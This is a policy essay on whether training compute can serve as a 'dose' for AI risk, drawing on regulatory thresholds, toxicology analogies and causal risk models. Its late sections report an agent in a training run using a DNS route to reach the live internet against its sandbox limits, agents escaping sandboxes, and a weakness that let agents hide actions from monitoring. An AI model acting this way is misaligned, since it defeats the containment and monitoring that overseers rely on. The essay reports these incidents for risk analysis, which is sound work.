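The protein model ESM3 used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU line. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of its specialised inputs and outputs. The revoked American order would have covered a model of this kind automatically, because its line for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a tenth of what ESM3 used. A lower line for such models makes sense if an operation spent on protein data is more hazardous than one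 spent on ordinary text, much as toxicologists set different limits for different chemicals, but nobody has measured how much more hazardous it is.

### Two justifications for a compute line

Someone could defend a compute threshold by arguing that compute is itself the dose:

1. The risk from a model rises with its capability.
2. Capability rises with training compute, across developers and across dates.
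3. The dose is fixed when training ends.
4. The risk belongs to the model, and depends little on where people use it.

If all four assumptions hold, a legislator can use the number of training operations alone to rank models by risk and decide which safeguards each model needs.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a weaker view. They call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks", and would use it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer must ultimately adopt. Regulators could require some precautions at once, provided they can later lift those that prove unnecessary.

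Using compute as a filter requires much weaker assumptions than using it as a dose. The threshold must leave few dangerous models below it, and the evaluation must distinguish the dangerous models above it from the harmless ones. There must also be few enough models above the threshold to evaluate each one properly. It doesn't matter whether a model trained with 10²⁷ operations is more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶, because both are evaluated.

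Heim and Koessler think the American order and the EU Act mostly use compute as a filter. The Act's duties to evaluate models and assess their risks fit that description. Its security duty is closer to treating compute as the dose, because it applies as soon as a model is in the class, whatever the evaluation finds. Under Recital 111, thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A filter can work without being a strong predictor. A smoke alarm predicts fires poorly if most alarms come from burnt toast, but it is useful as long as it rarely misses a fire.

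### The premises under each justification

The claim that risk rises with capability is plausible for cyberattacks, though the SaferAI models predicted lower damage in two of nine scenarios. It fails for the biases that Röttger and colleagues describe, which depend more on the number of users. This is a serious problem if compute is supposed to be the dose for every harm, but a compute threshold can still serve as a filter if other rules, such as the EU Act's criteria on users, cover bias. Heim and Koessler suggest that more capable models also tend to attract more users, so compute may partly track the number of users. But a cheap model built into a popular product could have far more users than the most capable model.

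The risk from a given capability can also fall as society adapts, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a Joint Research Centre study that Heim co-wrote.

Compute predicts capability well within one training recipe but much less well across developers and dates. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 despite probably having used less compute, which makes it a counterexample to treating compute as the dose. It doesn't undermine the use of a compute threshold as a filter, because outside estimates put both models above 10²⁵. A filter fails when it misses capable models below the threshold, and distillation is one way to produce them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million.

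The assumption that the dose is fixed when training ends has held up worst. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like an unimproved one trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. A legislator who wanted to cover every model that could match an unimproved 10²⁵ model would have to set the threshold as low as 5 × 10²³. A better harness or more computation at run time can also increase a model's abilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every compute-threshold regime it examined bases its threshold on training compute and that none imposes duties on inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. It concludes that thresholds are a useful pre-screen but don't govern what happens after training.

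Even the total at the end of training depends on what people count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning had typically added about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material tailored to that model. They describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models by similar methods, and Heim and Koessler's 14% figure is out of date for some of them.

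The last premise, that the risk belongs to the model, conflicts with evidence that tools, permissions and users change what the same model can do. The filter doesn't need this premise as long as the developer is a sensible party to ask for an evaluation. Heim and Koessler say that most requirements in a full regulatory system shouldn't depend on training compute. Rules for hospitals, banks and employers could address the settings in which people use a model. Where such rules are weak, passing the evaluation may give false reassurance, because an evaluator can't foresee every setting.

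### Missed models and needless catches

The two justifications lead to different errors. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 30 dangerous and 170 harmless. The evaluation flags nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten harmless ones. All these figures are invented, including how many models of each kind fall above each line.

| | Line at 10²⁴ | Line at 10²⁵ | Line at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
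| Dangerous models above the line | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless models above the line | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| **Compute decides the safeguards** | | | |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless models needlessly restricted | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| **Compute triggers an evaluation** | | | |
| Models to evaluate | 150 | 60 | 20 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Harmless models needlessly restricted | 12 | 4 | 1 |

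Adding an evaluation cuts the number of needless restrictions by nine-tenths. But it can't catch dangerous models below the compute threshold, and it misses some of those above it. Anyone who uses compute as a filter should therefore prefer a lower threshold than someone who uses it to decide on safeguards, because a harmless model above the threshold usually faces only an evaluation instead of full restrictions.

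Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise raising the EU line to 10²⁶. They think 10²⁵ catches too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and they would rather have regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. In the invented example, if a regulator can evaluate only 20 models a year and picks them at random from the 60 above 10²⁵, about seven will be dangerous and it will recognise six. With the line at 10²⁶, it can evaluate all 20 models above the line and recognise nine dangerous ones. A limit on how many models a regulator can evaluate can therefore justify a higher line, even though more dangerous models fall below it.

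The case is weaker if regulators can choose models better than at random, for example by starting with those that have unusual biological skills. It also depends on who does the evaluations. Under the EU Act, developers evaluate their own models, so the regulator's capacity limits how many evaluations it can check but not how many take place. Forecasts of the workload are also extremely uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected the total number of models above 10²⁵ at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

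A filter also lets regulators start early. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the Commission once it has committed resources to the main training run, typically days or weeks before training begins. Because there is no model to test yet, the notice mainly helps officials prepare and gives them little information about the model's risk.

### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She cites recent small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Llama 3 8B, for example, does better than Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

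A model's size doesn't determine its training compute, because developers can train a small model on far more text. Using the estimate 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. The newer Llama model did better with roughly a fifth of the compute. That gap is smaller than the gap in parameters, but ranking the two models by compute still clearly puts them in the wrong order.

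Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges what thresholds are for. They treat a threshold as a filter and would not expect it to rank models correctly. Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B are also both well below the American and European thresholds. They add that better algorithms gradually lower the compute needed for a given capability, which gives regulators time to adjust.

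That reply answers the misranking problem but is less convincing on timing. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 brought large gains with little extra training. A year after Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben and colleagues accepted that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They also wrote that compute-based governance would become ineffective if companies kept reusing the same base models and improving them afterwards with little extra compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time. OpenAI's o1 may be at least a partial example.

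Hooker's proposals include thresholds that move automatically as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Erben and colleagues also consider a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would follow the frontier without new legislation, but developers couldn't plan around it, and a leading company could shift its rivals' obligations by choosing when to disclose a large run.

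Her criticism is strongest against laws that rely on compute alone. The filter's defenders have to show that few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and they have argued for this but haven't counted such models. Heim and Koessler themselves acknowledge high uncertainty about the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute.

### Compute compared with other thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compares four kinds of threshold:

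| Basis of the threshold | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | A small company can build a dangerous model |
| The cost of training | Training compute, or the $100 million in SB 1047 | Cost and capability can diverge |
| The model | Results of risk evaluations | Tests are hard to standardise and come late |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Nobody knows it before release |

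The report concludes that compute is currently the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but works best in combination with other measures. It also notes that any threshold, like those in company frameworks, turns a continuous risk into a yes or no. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations hardly differs from one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵, but only the second triggers the EU presumption.

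SB 53 partly follows this advice by combining compute with revenue. However, revenue is a property of the developer, and the report generally gave little support to generic thresholds of that sort. Requiring both high compute and high revenue also spares some companies needless work, but it can't catch a model that the compute threshold alone would miss. To catch more dangerous models, a law needs an alternative criterion, so that it covers models with either high compute or, for example, many users. The EU Act comes closer to this because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

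### A trigger for pausing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds that would trigger a pause in AI development. It describes compute as an indirect proxy for risk but recommends it because regulators can measure it objectively and intervene early. It also predicts that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete, so it recommends that regulators be able to revise the number quickly.

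A pause requires a much more accurate proxy than a duty to notify does. If a regulator halts a training run because of its size, there is no finished model to evaluate and no second stage to correct a mistake. In the invented example, a pause at 10²⁶ would stop ten harmless models and ten dangerous ones, but not the other 20 dangerous models.

An advocate could reply that the errors aren't equally bad, since stopping a harmless model costs money and delays benefits, while permitting a catastrophic one may do irreversible harm. If the difference is large enough, a crude trigger can still be worth using. Regulators could also make the pause temporary and test smaller models built with the same recipe before deciding whether the run can continue, which would restore some of the second stage. But the argument for a pause then depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be, and much less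 on compute being a good measure of dose.

### Keeping a compute limit valid

Like a compute threshold, a workplace air limit restricts an external quantity. Toxicologists can defend the air limit because an animal study links concentrations to harm and the relation between the concentration in air and in blood stays fairly stable. But no study shows harm starting near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the capability a given amount of compute produces changes every year.

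A legislator could still justify a compute limit as a provisional filter, but would have to decide what it should track. A limit meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold, the lower end of the range that Erben and colleagues give. After three years, a limit that started at 10²⁵ should be at about 3.7 × 10²³ for the first purpose and 6.4 × 10²⁶ for the second, a factor of about 1,700 apart.

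The EU Act gives mixed support for a rising threshold. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as models improve. But models capable of helping with a serious attack don't become safe because better ones exist, and a rising threshold would release them from oversight even if society had not adapted to them. Erben and colleagues accept this consequence. They would use other rules to deal with capabilities that spread to cheaper models, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

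They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how capable recent models are and how fast algorithms are improving. They also raise the possibility of public funding for experiments that measure algorithmic progress, which are too expensive for most outsiders. Two reviews a year seems a reasonable minimum, because at fourfold annual growth the largest training runs double in compute between reviews.

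However, they would check the threshold by assessing the risk of only the models it catches. This can show that the line is too low, if most of those models prove harmless, but it can't show how many dangerous models the line misses. To find that out, someone would have to evaluate a fairly large sample of the models below it. If evaluators tested 50 randomly chosen models and found none dangerous, up to about 6% of the models below the line could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. In the invented example with the line at 10²⁵, that is about eight of the 140 models below it.

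Regulators would also have to check the reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest two independent estimates, one from the hardware used and one from the model's parameters and training text. In a comparison of 23 such pairs, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable for thresholds a factor of ten apart. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better training methods, and a regulator couldn't tell the two apart from performance alone.

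## Whether one number can serve as the dose

Toxicologists expect different harms to need different measures of dose. Coumarin's liver damage followed the peak concentration in the liver, while the DNA adducts that aristolochic acid leaves in the kidney should follow the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC). If a chemical causes several harms, each can have its own curve, with its own measure of dose on the horizontal axis, and regulators usually base the limit on whichever harm appears at the lowest exposure. The simplest proposal for AI is to do the same.

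### A different variable for each harm

A single ransomware gang supplies the intention and picks the target, so it mostly gains skill from AI. The natural measure of dose is then the model's score on cyber tasks when tested with the best harness the gang could build and without any safeguards the gang could remove. If this is right, training compute should not help predict the gang's damage once the score is known. The number of gangs with access matters only for the total damage across all gangs.

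A cyber score is no use as the dose for dependence on a chatbot. The trials by Kirk and colleagues suggest using sessions per user at a given level of warmth instead. Multiplying the average harm per user by the number of users then gives the total harm. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, but a dose-response curve doesn't have to rise steadily to be useful.

Loss of control fits this approach worst. It seems to require a system that can evade control, tends to do so, and can get the access it needs. Copies that cooperate may also be able to do things one copy can't. An investigator could track only the limiting factor, as METR does when it treats capability as the limit for current models. But the limiting factor can change as systems improve, and the exposure variable would then have to change too.

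If each harm has its own dose variable, nobody can say that one system is a larger dose than another overall. People can still compare the systems' expected harm, because responses can share a unit even when doses don't. Adding a year's ransomware losses to a year's cases of dependence would then require a value judgement about how many dollars one case is worth.

### Combining the variables

Radiation protection has a composite measure of dose that works. The starting point is the absorbed dose D, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays. A gray of alpha particles does far more damage than a gray of X-rays, because alpha particles release their energy along a short, dense track. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) therefore multiplies the absorbed dose by a radiation weight, which is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha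 particles. It then multiplies by a tissue weight, which reflects how much each organ contributes to the total harm when the whole body receives the same dose. The tissue weights add up to 1. Summing over all tissues T and radiation types R gives the effective dose E, in sieverts:

E = Σ (tissue weight) × Σ (radiation weight) × D.

| Exposure | Absorbed dose | Radiation weight | Tissue weight | Effective dose |
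|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, whole body | 1 mGy | 1 | 1 | 1 mSv |
| Alpha particles, lungs only | 1 mGy | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 mSv |
| X-rays, thyroid only | 10 mGy | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 mSv |

The thyroid exposure has the largest absorbed dose and the smallest effective dose.

The tissue weights come largely from data on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have estimated doses for more than 80,000 of them and followed their health for decades. The radiation weights draw on laboratory experiments. Committees then rounded the results and sometimes revised them. In 2007 the ICRP cut the weight for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08 and raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12.

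Effective dose, the best-known composite, is also limited to one class of harm, cancer and inherited damage. It averages over ages and sexes, and the ICRP advises against using it to calculate one person's risk. For burns and cataracts, specialists use the dose in the affected tissue instead.

The obvious composite for AI would be the product of capability, affordances and number of instances. Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 1 to 10 on each factor. One is a very skilled model in a research lab, with few copies and hardly any tools. The other is a middling model that a company has connected to some of its software.

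| | Capability | Affordances | Instances | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab model | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Office model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The lab model is the larger dose if the factors are added and the smaller if they are multiplied. In a sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another, which suits factors that each do harm on their own. A product shrinks towards zero if any factor does, which suits a harm that needs all of them. The product is more plausible for fraudulent payments, because even a skilled system can't make one without access to an account.

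The two formulas also depend on different features of the scales. If the assessor relabels the scores to run from 0 to 9, the lab model's product drops from 18 to zero, although the model hasn't changed. The gap between the sums stays the same. Multiplying scores therefore requires scales with a true zero, which rules out the five-level scales of autonomy. If the assessor counts instances in units a tenth as large, both instance scores are multiplied by ten. The sums become 30 and 36, which reverses their order, while the order of the products stays the same. Adding scores therefore requires a reason to treat a unit of one factor as equal to a unit of another.

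That reason would have to come from the weights. In a sum, each weight multiplies its factor. In a product, multiplying a factor by a constant never changes the ranking, so the weights have to be exponents:

dose = Cᵃ × Fᵇ × Nᶜ,

where C is capability, F is affordances and N is instances. The table sets all three exponents to 1. If a is 2 instead, the lab model scores 162 and the office model 81. The order reverses once a passes about 1.4, much as a small change in Haber's exponent reversed the ranking of the two fluorouracil infusions.

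Nobody has data comparable to the survivor data for estimating these exponents for AI, and they would probably differ between harms anyway. The exponent on capability might be close to zero for flooding a government consultation with fake comments. The exponent on instances could be well above 1 where copies cooperate. Experts could estimate the exponents, but the composite would then be a formula based on their opinions.

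Some doses can be calculated by multiplying quantities together, without choosing weights. For example, the most an agent can lose between reviews is payment limit × payments per hour × hours between reviews, and the units multiply to give dollars. This formula works because it follows from how the money could be lost. Doing the same for a more complicated harm requires writing down the whole causal chain.

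### A causal model with many inputs

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Jackson and colleagues argue that capability alone gives an incomplete picture, because the same capability can pose a manageable or an intolerable risk depending on the defences and attackers around it.

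Their worked case is phishing. In their illustrative network, variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. A smaller version with invented numbers shows how such a network behaves:

| Chance that an employee opens the email | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crude email | 1% | 10% |
| Expert-quality email | 5% | 40% |

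Better writing raises the chance that an employee opens a malicious email by 4 percentage points if the company has a strong filter and by 30 if it has a weak one. If half of malicious emails are expert-quality and 80% of companies have strong filters, the overall chance is 7.4%. The network can also be used to infer filter strength from the outcome. If an employee opened one of these emails, the probability that the company had a strong filter falls from 80% to 32%.

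Capability can enter such a network in more than one place. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm. More capable AI therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and the net effect on harm depends on which side uses it more. A curve of harm against capability would show only that net effect and would shift whenever defenders caught up.

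Where data are scarce, an expert's opinion can count as a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, with enough confidence to count as ten observations. If a later trial finds 50 successes in 100 attempts, the combined estimate is (3 + 50)/110, or 48%. The opinion strongly affects the estimate at first, and less as more evidence arrives.

Jackson and colleagues have built only toy networks so far. They report that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities, a gap that the benchmark-to-harm models fill with expert judgement. Size is also a problem, because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

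*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves. It warns that the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current risk models assume no correlation, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. This assumption can cause large errors. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the time when one underlying skill decides them all.

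Workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are this poor, and they were moving toward a consensus that several models are better than a single comprehensive one. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage and still rank the available defences in the same order, which is enough for someone choosing a defence. Participants also suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Some of the people who worked on the Bayesian networks and the SaferAI models also wrote the workshop report, so its support for risk modelling is unsurprising, but it describes the weaknesses openly.

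An investigator can still draw a dose-response curve from a causal model by fixing every input except one and plotting the outcome against it. In the phishing table, the curve for writing quality is shallow with a strong filter and steep with a weak one. One number is adequate when the other inputs hardly vary between the systems being compared. An assessor could reasonably use capability alone to rank ten models that all run in the same chat window, but not to compare the lab model with the office model.

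### Variables that rise together

All three answers need evidence about which variables matter, and the historical record is a poor source of it because training compute, capability, access to tools and the number of users have all grown over the past few years. Suppose that C, F and N each double every year and harm grows eightfold. The formulas C × F × N, C³ and N³ all fit this record perfectly. Their predictions differ only once the variables stop moving together. If a government froze the number of copies, C × F × N would predict that harm grows fourfold a year, C³ that it grows eightfold, and N³ that it doesn't grow.

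The objection is correct about trends, but differences between systems are also evidence. At any date, some systems are high on one variable and low on another. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores depended heavily on the harness.

Experiments can separate the variables. The persuasion experiment did so for compute by giving open models of different sizes the same post-training. A fuller design would test three variables at once in a simulated company, with two models of different skill, two levels of access, and either one copy or ten. The experimenter would run each of the eight combinations many times and count how often confidential records leak.

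Such a design could also distinguish a sum from a product. Suppose that giving the weaker model email access raises its leak rate from 1% to 3% of runs, and that the stronger model leaks in 2% of runs without email. The effects add if email raises the stronger model's rate to 4%, and multiply if it raises the rate to 6%.

Capability is the hardest of the three to vary on its own, because replacing one model with another also changes what the system tends to do. Experimenters could reduce this problem by giving a single model more or less computation at run time, though that might change its behaviour in other ways too. A leak in a simulated company is also only a stand-in for a real one. Still, such experiments would be much better evidence than a chart showing that all the quantities rise together.

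### When developers match access to capability

A second source of confusion is familiar from medicine. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug can look deadly because of who receives it. AI developers tend to put the tightest limits on their most capable models, which can have the opposite effect and make capability look harmless.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires extra monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company extended the requirement to every use of Astra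 with tools.

An invented example shows what this could do to the data. Suppose these are the true rates of serious incidents per deployment:

| | Narrow access | Wide access | Share with wide access | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5% | 2% | 90% | 1.85% |
| Stronger model | 1% | 6% | 10% | 1.5% |

The stronger model is more dangerous at either level of access, but its average incident rate is lower because few customers can give it wide access. An analyst who plotted incident rates against capability alone would wrongly conclude that greater capability reduces incidents.

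In September 2026 OpenAI made a decision that depended on both capability and access. Rediff's *OpenAI halts training of top AI models after agent bypasses curbs* describes the incident behind it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it discovered that the DNS resolver, which looks up website addresses, could reach the live internet, and it used this route to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more.

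OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". It's unclear whether the tool condition also applied to training and evaluation, though Rediff takes it to apply only to inference. On either reading, the pause on inference covered only top models with tools, not weaker models with the same tools or top models without any.

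No single candidate for the dose would have produced that line. A limit on compute or capability would have stopped the top models even when they had no tools, and a limit on tools would have stopped the weaker models as well. The decision fits a dose calculated by multiplying capability by tool access, which stays low if either factor is low. However, the decision shows only how one company judged the danger after an incident, and that judgement could be wrong.

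The incident also shows that recorded access can be inaccurate. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so a dataset built from the company's settings would have recorded the model as having no internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Access and capability were therefore linked even before the company responded to either.

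OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company cut access because it could do so within days, whereas making a model less capable would defeat the purpose of training it. This made the data harder to interpret, because some of the most capable models now had some of the least access.

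Developers could break the connection by assigning access at random. A company launching a new payment tool could give it to a random half of its customers first and compare the two halves' rates of fraud and error a month later. That would be acceptable for mild and reversible harms. For worse harms, the random assignment would have to happen inside a sealed simulation, which the September incident shows can leak.

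Published rules would also help. If a rule sets a cut-off such as "Sol capability or higher", an analyst can compare models just above the cut-off with models just below it, which have similar skill but different safeguards. But few models sit near any such cut-off, so this method would rarely give a firm answer.

### Harms nobody has observed

The hardest objection is that investigators cannot test a measure of dose against the worst outcomes, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. They can also infer little about the risk from an uneventful record, since ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a constant chance of up to 26% a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, but the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes.

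In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Unlike the catastrophe, the smaller failures could be observed. The workshop report suggests a similar approach for AI. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, researchers can check that figure with a human uplift trial. Such trials may soon be the only source of a baseline, since real attackers who work without AI are getting harder to find.

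Jackson and colleagues recommend three further tests that don't require a catastrophe: whether the network's structure matches what investigators know about real attacks, whether its outputs agree with the results of expert red-teaming, and whether it would have predicted a new incident from the information available beforehand. They point out that researchers have used networks of this kind for ship collisions, which are also rare and badly documented.

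These tests can show that a model is wrong, but a model that passes them could still be wrong about a catastrophe. Testing each link doesn't reveal a route to disaster that nobody thought to include. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways its developers never considered. Smaller incidents might also depend on different variables from a catastrophe. For example, unauthorised actions in tests could depend mostly on access, and a real loss of control mostly on how many copies could cooperate. A measure chosen because it predicts unauthorised actions well could then predict loss of control poorly.

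Near misses also have to be recorded before anyone can learn from them. The Straits Times reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

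For the most serious harms, the choice of exposure variable depends partly on judgement about mechanism. An assessor can make this less risky by repeating the analysis with several measures, as the European food safety panel does for chemicals. If one deployment ranks as more dangerous than another by capability, reachable access and the number of communicating copies, a regulator can act on that ranking without knowing which measure is right. If the rankings differ, the regulator at least knows which experiment to fund next.
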